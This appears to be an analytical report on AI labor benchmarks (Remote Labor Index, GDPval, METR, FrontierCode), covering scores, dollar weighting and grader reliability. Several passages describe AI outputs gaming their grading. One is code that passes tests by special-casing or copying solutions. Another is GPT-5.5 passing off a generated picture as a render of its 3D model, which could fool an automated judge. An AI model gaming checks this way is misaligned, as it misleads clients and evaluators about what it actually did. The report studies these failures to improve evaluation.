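| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
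| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Manus, an AI agent from the company Butterfly Effect, was the best system at launch. It completed only two more projects than GPT-5, so the launch ranking means very little.

Mazeika and colleagues wrote that the scores would come from the 230 private projects, with the other ten made public. But the published rates match whole numbers of projects out of 240, and several are impossible with 230, so the scores seem to include the public projects. Training a model on all ten could raise its score by up to about 4 percentage points. That would have been enough to overturn the early rankings, but it is too little to explain Fable 5's result.

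Fable 5's score was at first slightly higher. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported it as 16.1% on July 6, when the evaluation was still incomplete. The US government had restricted access to the model in June, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators had results for only 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would still have scored 14.6%. These percentages imply that it had completed 35 projects. The missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, according to the Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026).

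Anthropic announced on June 30 that the government had lifted the restrictions and that it would begin restoring access the next day (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). By late July, the leaderboard showed 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects, probably because Fable 5 had attempted the remaining 22 projects and completed three of them. Opus 4.8 may have done some of this work, because RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026) notes that the restored Fable 5 handed it some routine coding and debugging. With only 22 projects involved, this could hardly have changed the overall result.

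Scale Labs gives no margin of error. Treating the 240 projects as a random sample of such work gives a 95% interval of about 12 to 21% for Fable 5 and 5 to 13% for Opus 4.8. The intervals overlap slightly, but the 18-project gap between the models is still unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are only five projects apart, which could easily be due to chance.

### How much of the rise came from the test setup

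The models tested in July were newer, but they also ran under better conditions. At launch, AI systems that could operate a graphical desktop used a scaffold from Scale AI, and the others typed commands in one called OpenHands. They had tools for generating images, speech and video, and could spend up to $30 on each project. Using a desktop did not help every model, since GPT-5 completed four projects by typing commands and only two with the desktop scaffold.

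For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, which are both coding tools. It added a tool that let the models click, type and use screenshots to see the screen before and after each action. The models worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, such as Blender for 3D modeling and Audacity for sound. They had up to 24 hours for each project and could use a powerful graphics processor for jobs such as rendering. The budget rose to $50 per project, and to $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run.

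The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent as a critic, because it had noticed that AI systems tend to overrate their own work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the result against the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises its work until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results, but did not publish by how much.

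The new setup could have a substantial effect on scores. In GDPval, telling GPT-5 to inspect its files before submitting them raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. On RLI, a 5-point gain would be 12 projects, more than the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Testing an older model in the new setup would be the simplest way to find out how much the setup contributed, but nobody seems to have published such a score.

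The published scores put a rough limit on how much the setup could have contributed to the rise in the record, from ten projects for Opus 4.6 to 38 for Fable 5. Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects, and its gain of ten over Opus 4.6 could have come from the model, the setup or both. Fable 5 completed 18 more than Opus 4.8 with the same scaffold, critic and time limit. Nearly two thirds of the rise therefore occurred between two models that worked under almost the same conditions.

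The remaining difference is the budget, which was three times as large for Fable 5. Fable 5's higher price offset part of the increase, and the Center for AI Safety set the limits so that relatively few projects would reach them. The extra budget may explain a few of the 18 projects, but probably not most of them.

The comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is therefore the most reliable in the series. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is a valid measure of how much the best available AI systems improved, since a customer could also use a critic and a larger budget. But it overstates how much the models themselves improved over those months.

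### The 41.3% score of Fable 5.2

Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two days later, Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) cited Anthropic's published comparisons, in which Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on RLI, Claude Opus 5.5 about 21.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. These appear to be the newest scores on the index.

The leaderboard from late July predates all three results, and Hinchcliffe does not say who graded the work. That matters because an automated judge that the Center for AI Safety tried gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high.

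It seems more likely than not that Scale's human evaluators graded Fable 5.2's projects, as before, though the evidence doesn't prove it. The three percentages match 99, 51 and 50 projects out of 240, which suggests that the models attempted the full set. Most of that set is private, so the organizations behind the index were probably involved. The Center for AI Safety also invites developers to submit models for evaluation, and Scale Labs carries out the human grading.

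If the same people graded all three models in similar setups, Fable 5.2's lead of 48 projects is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are effectively tied. Fable's improvement between July and November is less certain, because the budget, scaffold and time limit for the new runs are unknown.

The best score was 2.5% at launch and has doubled about four times in a little over a year, or roughly once every three months. Hinchcliffe warns against projecting this pace far into the future. The pace also has to slow because the score can't exceed 100%, and one more doubling would bring it to 83%.

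The early doublings could have come from steady rather than exponential growth in the models' underlying ability. At the low end of the S-shaped curve in METR's formula, σ(x) is close to eˣ, so each equal gain in x multiplies the score by about the same factor. The progress that looks linear on GDPval would therefore look exponential on RLI, where scores began near zero.

### How the work fails

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the written explanations from roughly 400 evaluations to find out why AI deliverables failed when the index launched. Many deliverables had more than one problem, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

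| Problem | Share of AI deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of simple shapes, robotic voices |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video lasting 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, missing source files |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files, wrong formats |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

Incomplete work was much more common in the RLI than in GDPval, where even the worst model left out a requested deliverable in less than 8% of its samples. GDPval tasks usually require one or a few ordinary office files, while an RLI project may require a finished video or a 3D model with several matching pictures. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to the AI systems' inability to check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, game development and web development.

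The few successes were in narrower kinds of work. AI systems made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and produced logos, reports and interactive charts. They could do these jobs largely by writing text or code, or with a single call to a tool that generates or edits images or sound.

The leaderboard still gave the launch percentages in July 2026, and nobody appears to have published a new count. The four categories still fit the failures of newer models, but the proportions have probably changed. A critic that opens every file and compares it with the brief should catch an empty file or a video that is far too short. Fable 5's ring failed on quality, which is harder for the critic to judge because the critic is itself an AI system with similar weaknesses. Inconsistencies also still occur. For example, GPT-5.5 delivered an AI-generated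 picture of a bathroom that did not match its own crude 3D model.

AI systems also still had difficulty using professional software. Clark describes OSWorld 2.0, a test of 108 computer tasks that involve several programs and take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and averaged 54.8% with partial credit. The OSWorld 2.0 researchers found that AI systems had the most trouble tracking many items, resolving conflicting information and adapting to changing requirements.

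The automation rate gives no partial credit, so a ring with clumsy prongs counts as a failure just as an empty folder does. An AI could therefore improve for months without raising its score if clients still rejected its work, then raise it quickly once it learned to fix the last few faults.

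## What a score in dollars measures

The automation rate counts a small logo and a $10,000 job equally. A score in dollars gives more weight to work that cost more. There is a strong case for this, because the prices mostly come from real transactions and put different kinds of work on one scale. Without prices, it would be hard to add a 3D model of a ring to a translated contract. Economists use prices in the same way to combine everything a country produces into GDP.

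A score in dollars also depends less on how people divide up work than a count of completed projects does. If a client splits a $1,000 website into ten $100 jobs, an AI that can do all of it completes ten projects instead of one, but it still earns $1,000.

### How benchmarks turn success into dollars

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025) uses the simplest method. A model's score is the sum of the Upwork payouts for the software jobs it completes, out of a total of about $1 million.

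The Remote Labor Index has a similar measure, called dollars earned, for a wider range of work. The value of each project is the cost that the freelancer reported, and the 240 projects add up to $143,991. Mazeika and colleagues published these results at launch:

| AI system | Projects completed | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Share of all dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
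| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

GPT-5 completed one project fewer than Grok 4 but earned 38% more. Every system's share of the dollars was less than half its automation rate. The completed projects were worth about $230 on average, close to the median for the whole set but far below the mean. All six systems together earned $5,768, less than the value of a single project above $10,000.

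For newer models, the Scale Labs leaderboard shows only automation rates. Claude Fable 5 earned about 6% of the set's total dollar value if the 38 projects it completed were worth $230 each, and about 16% if they were worth the set's average.

Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much money AI would save someone who wanted all 240 projects done. They call this "autoflation":

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(c_H, c_AI) / Σ c_H

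Here c_H is the freelancer's price for a project and c_AI is the cost of the cheapest AI system that completed it. If no AI completed the project, c_AI is infinite and the freelancer's price applies. The paper shows the results only in a chart, but its table of earnings implies that autoflation was below 5% at launch, even if no two systems completed the same project.

The leaderboard describes a similar measure, cost savings, but calculates it by averaging the percentage saved on each project. Saving 90% on a $100 job therefore counts as much as saving 90% on a $10,000 job.

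GDPval uses money mainly to choose its occupations, by total wages. Patwardhan and colleagues also gave each task a dollar value by multiplying its estimated hours by the occupation's median hourly wage. Within one occupation, this value depends only on how long the task takes a person, which is also what a time horizon uses. The win-or-tie rate doesn't use the dollar values, and each occupation supplies five of the 220 released tasks regardless of its total wages. GPT-5.4's rate of 83% therefore doesn't mean that AI could do 83% of the work that people in these occupations are paid $3 trillion to do.

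### How the weighting changes the answer

Suppose a benchmark has 80 projects worth $100 each and 20 worth $2,000 each, for a total of $48,000. Agent A completes 40 of the $100 projects, and Agent B completes ten of the $2,000 projects. Neither completes any others. Each attempt costs $10 to run.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 40% | 10% |
| Share of all dollars earned | 8% | 42% |
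| Autoflation | 7.5% | 41.5% |
| Cost savings averaged over projects | 36% | 10% |

Agent A scores four times as high as Agent B on the first measure but only a fifth as high on the second. The results of the two ways of calculating savings differ just as much. A company can use the automation rate to estimate how many of its small clients might stop hiring freelancers, and the dollar score to estimate how much of its revenue is at risk.

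Weighting by dollars also makes a score less precise. If an agent has about the same chance of success on every project, the weighted score is as precise as an unweighted score on (Σw)²/Σw² projects, where w is each project's price. In this example, that is 48,000² / 80,800,000, or about 29 projects instead of 100. The Remote Labor Index has the same problem because its mean price is about three times its median.

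Both measures of savings leave out the cost of failed attempts and of checking the work, which GDPval's review-and-redo formula at least partly includes. These costs can be large when success is rare. At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, a client who paid $50 per attempt would spend about $316 on attempts for each acceptable deliverable, more than the median project's original cost of $200.

### What a price reflects

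A price depends partly on how many people can do the work and partly on where they live. The Remote Labor Index uses the prices of freelancers who had earned roughly $10 an hour on Upwork. India and the Philippines are Upwork's largest sources of freelance work after the United States, according to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). GDPval uses US wages, so the same report could have very different values in the two benchmarks.

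The price also depends on the client and the date of the sale. A large company may pay far more for a logo than a local shop would. Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust for inflation, although most of the projects with known dates were up to five years old. For the 33 projects they had found online, they asked the creators what their labor was worth. Those values may be reasonable, but they are weaker evidence than a completed sale.

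None of this shows how hard the work is for an AI. Scarcity comes closest, but it reflects which skills are rare among people. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a summary of research in the journal *Organization Science*, reports that high-earning freelancers lost more work and pay than others after tools like ChatGPT appeared, so their high earnings did not mean that AI would struggle to compete with them.

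A price is also a poor measure of how much influence the work gives someone over events. Water is cheaper than diamonds, although people can't live without it, because a price reflects the value of one more unit rather than the importance of the whole supply. A support technician who can reset every password in a company may earn less per hour than the animator who makes its advertisements. That access matters more than pay when the concern is what an AI could do against people's wishes.

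### What happens to prices once AI can do the work

If an AI can make a $200 logo for $5, competition should push the market price of such logos toward $5. The Remote Labor Index would still count the logo as $200, because its prices are fixed. A perfect score of $143,991 would be the amount people used to pay for the work, and no AI company could expect to collect that much.

Prices for some freelance work already seem to be falling. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article about freelance websites, reports Upwork figures for generative AI and creative production. In the first quarter of 2026, the number of contracts rose 90% from a year earlier, while average earnings per contract fell 13%. The contracts may have become smaller, so the 13% may not be purely a fall in price. Total earnings still grew by about 65%, since 1.90 × 0.87 is about 1.65.

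Spending on a kind of work can rise while each job pays less. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) similarly argues that lower costs may raise demand so much that an industry hires more people even as AI makes each of them more productive. These effects make it hard to infer AI's abilities from spending.

Demand for cheap freelance jobs is also falling. Upwork told investors that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less, according to an article in 虎嗅网. The article also cites the data company Vollna, which examined more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found that postings had fallen in 11 of 12 categories, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. At least half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index cost $200 or less, which puts them in the price range where Upwork reported weaker demand.

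Upwork (2026) reported that average spending per contract reached a record in the third quarter, up 9% from a year earlier, as clients moved toward larger and more complex work. This average can rise even while prices fall, because it also depends on the mix of projects. In the example above, the average project costs $480. If half of the $100 projects disappear, the average rises to $733, even though no project has become more expensive.

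New work appears too. Clients spent $112 million on freelancers with AI skills that quarter, 55% more than a year earlier and about 12% of all spending on Upwork. A fixed set of older projects is useful for comparing AI systems over time, but it becomes less like the current market as work changes.

### Two studies of the freelance market

On November 10, 2026, OpenAI and Upwork released *Work at the Frontier*, a study of how AI is changing freelance work. Part of the study compares AI-related job postings with other postings in the same subcategory and month, using data through April 2026. Makhana Mornings reports that AI-related postings had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher, but hourly rates only 1.5% higher. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days if the job was AI-related.

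The larger budgets therefore seem to reflect longer jobs more than higher hourly pay. A client paying for 41% more hours at a 1.5% higher rate would spend about 43% more, which is not far from 52%. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different sets of contracts, and posted rates may differ from what clients finally paid. It still suggests that a large payout often reflects long work, which a time horizon would also measure.

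The comparison can't show whether an AI could have done these jobs alone, because it covers work that clients wanted to hire people for. It also shows only a correlation. Clients with ambitious projects may be more likely to ask for AI, in which case AI did not make the projects bigger.

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (2026) examined whether AI had changed what clients look for in a freelancer. Siddiq and Zhang followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers across 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They gave each freelancer's type of work an AI exposure score from earlier research. The score is the share of tasks that a person could do at least twice as fast with a language model, at the same quality. It is 0.80 for legal translation, 0.20 for accounting and 0.02 for photography.

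They then compared how demand for more and less exposed work changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Subtracting one change from the other removes anything that affected all freelancers equally, such as a general slowdown. Contracts for the most exposed work fell by about 7% relative to unexposed work. Over the last four quarters of the data, the fall was 9.6%.

Siddiq and Zhang also trained a model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would get in a quarter. The model used freelancers' descriptions of themselves, their credentials, their reputation on Upwork and their hourly rate. To measure what each of these contributed, Siddiq and Zhang ran the model with every combination of the four and averaged the difference each one made. In the most exposed work, the contributions of the first three fell by a combined 7.8%, while that of the hourly rate rose by 1.1%.

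These percentages refer to changes in predicted demand, so clients did not necessarily give skill 7.8% less attention. The four contributions must also add up to the model's prediction, so some of them must fall when it does. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this, and put more weight on the finding that price's contribution rose while the total shrank.

The study also found that cheaper freelancers in the most exposed work won about 3.2% more contracts than expected after ChatGPT's release, and 7.9% more in the last year of the data, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). The extra demand for people with strong profiles shrank by 6.2%, and by 10.3% toward the end.

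This is fairly good evidence that clients used to pay partly for scarce skills, and that AI has made those skills less scarce. It doesn't show that prices fell, because Siddiq and Zhang saw each person's hourly rate only once, in March 2026. They also had no data on freelancers who had closed their accounts, and they counted contracts rather than dollars. The influence of price was already shifting slightly before ChatGPT, though by only about a seventh of the later effect.

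The study also shows that demand can fall before AI can do whole projects. By March 2026, when the data ended, demand for the most exposed work had dropped by nearly 10%, while the best published Remote Labor Index score for any model then available was 4.2%. The two figures cover different mixes of work, since translation is highly exposed and the index contains a lot of design and animation. But a client who drafts a translation with ChatGPT may need a freelancer for only an hour of corrections, or not at all, even if the draft would have failed as finished work.

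## Who decides that the work is good enough

Clients can judge work by using it, but benchmarks need a faster method. METR's time horizons rely mostly on programs that run tests, GDPval on experts who choose between deliverables, and the Remote Labor Index on evaluators who judge the work as a reasonable client would. GDPval-AA uses automated judges. The same work can pass one of these checks and fail another.

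### Code that passes its tests

A test program runs the AI's code and checks whether it behaves as it should. Repeating a test costs almost nothing, but it covers only the behavior its author thought to check. An AI can cheat by writing code that works only in the tested cases or by copying a published solution.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with human review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects. The maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. The AI's code passed the maintainers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to go into the project.

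Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the sample is very small. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took, so the AI had done a useful part of the job.

METR (2026) ran a larger study with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing which changes came from an AI. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a full score, so an AI with a 34% approval rate would get 50%. Even after this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions averaged 24 percentage points lower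 than scores based on tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Their reasons ranged from untidy code to changes that broke something else or didn't solve the problem. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each model had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise, and because better instructions might have prevented many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

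OpenAI points out that tests can also reject valid solutions, because programmers often write them to check one particular change. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one issue.

### What this means for time horizons

METR also used these results to calculate two time horizons for each model:

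| Model | Horizon according to tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR estimates a roughly sevenfold difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the exact ratios are unreliable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. The maintainers' standard may also be too strict. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so unless METR corrected for this, an AI would need about three quarters of the human approval rate to reach 50%.

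A constant sevenfold gap would not change how fast horizons grow. AI systems would produce acceptable work of a given length about ten months after they first passed tests on it, because sevenfold is about 2.8 doublings and horizons have recently doubled every 3.6 months. METR could not establish whether the gap is constant. Scores based on maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that were the best of their time.

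The same ratio may not apply to METR's main set of tasks, many of which don't require code that fits into a large project with strict rules. But the 2025 study suggests that the grading matters more than the choice of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour on METR's main set, so its 38% success rate on issues averaging 1.3 hours is about what one would expect. The model was about as good at making code work as its horizon implied, but it fell short on requirements that the tests didn't cover.

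METR's November 2026 update includes some tasks that its own researchers score. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move toward more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

### Adding maintainers' standards to automatic grading

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a coding benchmark whose automatic grading includes maintainers' standards. More than 20 maintainers helped the software company Cognition create 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each, or at least 6,000 hours of skilled work before any model attempts a task, although grading takes little work afterward. Besides ordinary tests, programs check whether the AI changed more than it needed to. They also run the AI's own tests on the original faulty code, where a useful test should fail. An AI model grades qualities such as readability. To find loopholes,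 each task's author tried to pass with a deliberately bad solution, as a lazy programmer might.

One task requires a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The user sees the same text, but if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings would go there. An ordinary test of the output would miss this, but the maintainer considered it serious enough to reject the change. Opus 4.8 had the best scores when the benchmark launched in June 2026, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

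Even this grading needed changes. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revised version that scores a run zero if the AI consulted a source containing the solution. Cognition has since moved to version 2.0.

Written criteria also allow partial credit, which can be misleading. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded AI systems on tasks that Epoch AI staff regularly do. The best systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, but a report that meets two thirds of its requirements may still be useless to an employer.

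### How far human graders agree

People can notice problems that are hard to write a test for, such as a robotic voice or a cluttered diagram, but they are expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that a GDPval grader's first review of a task cost $86 on average at typical wages. If every review cost that much, the 1,980 comparisons behind one model's score would cost about $170,000. Grading one AI system on the Remote Labor Index takes roughly 137 hours, because three evaluators each spend 11.4 minutes on each of 240 projects. Scale Labs lists this as a limitation because it makes frequent testing difficult.

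The index's evaluators work quickly, partly because they can stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable. Mazeika and colleagues expect reviews to take longer as AI work improves and its faults become harder to spot. They trained the evaluators to recognize common faults, such as nonsensical text in pictures, and told them not to penalize an AI for small flaws that the professional's version shared.

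Two of the researchers regraded 50 randomly chosen projects to check whether evaluators were rejecting good work. They found no such mistakes, which puts the error rate below 5.8% with 95% confidence. But the best AI system at launch completed only 2.5% of projects, so evaluators could still have rejected more acceptable work than they accepted.

The index's evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for GDPval's graders. Agreement was easier for the index's evaluators because almost every deliverable failed, while GDPval's graders were choosing between deliverables that were often close in quality. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean that the index's evaluators were more reliable. If GDPval's graders had chosen at random, with no ties, they would have agreed about half the time.

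The two benchmarks also calculate agreement differently. GDPval gives half credit when one grader sees a tie and another prefers one side. The Remote Labor Index uses a more similar measure when it compares two AI systems, since evaluators can choose either system or call them equal. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time and opposite answers 5.9% of the time. In the remaining 37.2%, one evaluator saw a tie and the other did not. With GDPval's half credit, agreement would be 56.9 + 37.2/2, or about 75.5%, close to GDPval's 70.8%. Most of the apparent difference in reliability therefore seems to come from what evaluators are asked and how their agreement is scored.

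The 94.4% agreement rate is also weak evidence of how often evaluators would agree about current models' work. Fable 5.2 has a reported automation rate of 41.3%, and two evaluators who each accepted that share of its work at random would agree only about 52% of the time. Nobody seems to have published a newer agreement rate for these stronger models.

### Automated judges

Automated graders can assess work that has no single right answer far more cheaply than people can. RAND, a research organization, found that its automated graders were off by 9 to 25 percentage points on average. The best one did about as well as a small group of nonexperts and cost several orders of magnitude less.

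GDPval's automated judge agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, about five points less than the experts agreed with one another. Chance agreement would be around 50%, so the gap is more serious than it looks. The judge is based on GPT-5 and agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to rate their own output higher. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 released tasks because the judge could not grade them reliably. The judge had no internet access, could run only Python code and had trouble with sounds other than speech.

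Average agreement also doesn't show whether mistakes go in one direction. A majority vote among three people removes many of their mistakes if those mistakes are unrelated, but if a judge consistently overrates a certain kind of work, grading more of that work won't correct the score.

The Center for AI Safety encountered this problem in July 2026, when it tried an automated judge on the Remote Labor Index. The judge was an AI agent that opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers calibrated it on work by Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max, adjusting a single threshold to match the 3.3% acceptance rate from human evaluators. They then tried the judge on two newer models.

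| Work graded | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | About 3% | About 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

For GPT-5.5, these rates mean that people accepted 15 projects and the judge accepted 43. Even if those 43 included all 15 good deliverables, the judge also accepted 28 of the 225 that people had rejected, or about 12%. It had accepted only about 3% of all the older models' work, so its error rate on unacceptable work must have risen about fourfold. The threshold that had screened out crude failures let through too many of the more polished ones.

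The judge still ranked the models in much the same order as humans did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. Such a judge can help track which models are improving, but its acceptance rate can't replace the automation rate. Dividing the acceptance rate by a fixed number wouldn't correct it, because the judge overestimated the two new models by different amounts and didn't overestimate the old ones.

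The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge failed because inspecting a project requires the same skill with professional software that AI systems lack when doing the work. The new test setup may also have contributed, because the newer models revised their work to satisfy an AI critic. If the critic and the judge overlooked the same faults, these revisions would have made the work especially likely to fool the judge.

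*Vibe Patenting* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI-written patent applications. It compares an automated judge with a patent attorney and concludes that a better score from the judge does not by itself show that an expert would find the work better.

Automated judges do better in some other settings. In *PRBench* (2025), three automated judges and a group of experts checked AI answers to 101 professional tasks against detailed lists of criteria. Two of the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that when comparing AI-written research reports, a GPT-5.5 judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. But that test used only ten pairs of reports.

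In both cases the judge could read the whole deliverable as text, without operating a 3D modeling program. But a judge can be unreliable even when the work is all text. *BenGER* (2026), a study of legal reasoning in German law, tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could stand in for an expert grader. The model passed the test on solutions written by people but failed it on those written by AI. A judge that works well on human work therefore needs to be checked separately on AI work.

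### A picture in place of a 3D model

The bathroom project in the Remote Labor Index shows how a judge can go wrong. The client supplied a scanned property plan, photos and measurements. A designer would normally use these to build a 3D model of the new bathroom and render pictures from it. The pictures then show the planned room, and the designer can move a wall and render them again.

GPT-5.5's 3D model of the bathroom was misshapen and had no surface textures. Its picture of the room looked good, but the picture came from an image generator and did not show the 3D model. A client might have liked the picture and discovered the problem only when a builder asked for the design. A grader has to open the 3D file and compare its geometry with the picture to catch the substitution. The Center for AI Safety uses this case to explain why a judge that can't reliably operate the software would be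 fooled.

It is unclear whether GPT-5.5 was trying to deceive anyone or just using the easiest tool for making a picture. Either way, training models to satisfy a judge that looked only at the pictures would reward this kind of substitution.

Human graders can learn from such cases, and benchmark designers can close loopholes in later versions. But a grader judges finished work once, while someone trying to stop an AI could keep watching it, set traps and change the checks as soon as it found a way around them.

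## Whether work that takes people longer is harder for AI

A time horizon is informative only if an AI succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. In METR's formula, β measures how fast the odds of success fall as human time increases. On METR's tasks β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 (e^0.6). If β were zero, an AI would do equally well on ten-minute and ten-hour tasks, so no task length would mark the limit of its ability.

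AI is likely to succeed less often on longer tasks, because they usually have more steps and one bad step can ruin the result. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 10 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37% of the time. However, the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to its number of steps, and even a short task can include a step that the AI can't do at all.

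*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half the models have a slope (β) below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, doubling the time a task takes people raises a model's odds of failure by only 28%, and METR considers a time horizon meaningless when the slope is that shallow.

### The July 2026 test on freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index includes the freelancer's working time for every project, so it allows a direct test of whether longer projects are harder for AI. At launch, AI systems completed too few projects for the test to be worthwhile. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by human time and calculated each model's success rate in each group. The rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The center published the rates as a chart, without the underlying numbers.

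The Center for AI Safety gave examples that might explain this. A skilled person can transcribe a piece of music or test a real-time video game fairly quickly, but current models can't do either. Digital art and coding can take a person hours, and models finish some of this work in minutes. The center concluded that time horizons fit the index poorly, though they work in specific fields such as coding. It still reports the automation rate as its main score, and notes that the pattern may change as models improve.

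All these examples compare different kinds of work. They suggest that a short music job can be harder for an AI than a long programming job, but they don't show whether a long programming job is harder than a short one.

### How combining fields can hide a slope

Suppose an index contains only coding and audio projects, and the AI does worse on long projects in both fields:

| | Short projects | Long projects |
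|---|---|---|
| Success in coding | 80% | 60% |
| Success in audio | 5% | 2% |
| Coding's share of projects | 30% | 50% |
| Overall success | 27.5% | 31% |

Overall success rises because more of the long projects are in the field where the AI is strong, an example of Simpson's paradox. If coding made up 40% of both groups, overall success would fall from 35% to about 25%.

The same thing could be happening in the Remote Labor Index, since the work that the Center for AI Safety describes as easy for models also takes people a long time. Results by human time within each category would show whether it is, but nobody appears to have published them. They would also be very noisy, because the index has only about ten projects per category, and even Claude Fable 5 completed fewer than two of them on average. It would be better to fit one slope to all the projects while giving each category its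 own average success rate, which compares only projects of the same kind.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, 2026) reports results within fields for a much larger set of tasks. The researchers tested 41 models on about 12,000 examples of more than 6,000 job tasks that involve text. People with experience of the work rated the responses, and a response counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The average success rate was 60%, and it was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that take people ten times as long.

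On the log-odds scale that METR's formula uses, the drop was 0.27 for each tenfold increase, or about 0.08 per doubling, well below METR's cutoff of 0.25. The same analysis of METR's data gives a drop of 1.08 per tenfold increase, four times as steep.

The slope is also shallow within individual fields, so combining them doesn't explain the result. Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve for each of 22 job families. Eleven had clearly negative slopes, from −0.14 to −0.39 per tenfold increase in task length, and the other eleven were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even computer and mathematical work had a slope of only −0.29. The field mattered much more than the length. Models succeeded on 50% of legal tasks and 69% of installation, maintenance and repair tasks, a gap about as large as the effect of making a task a thousand times longer.

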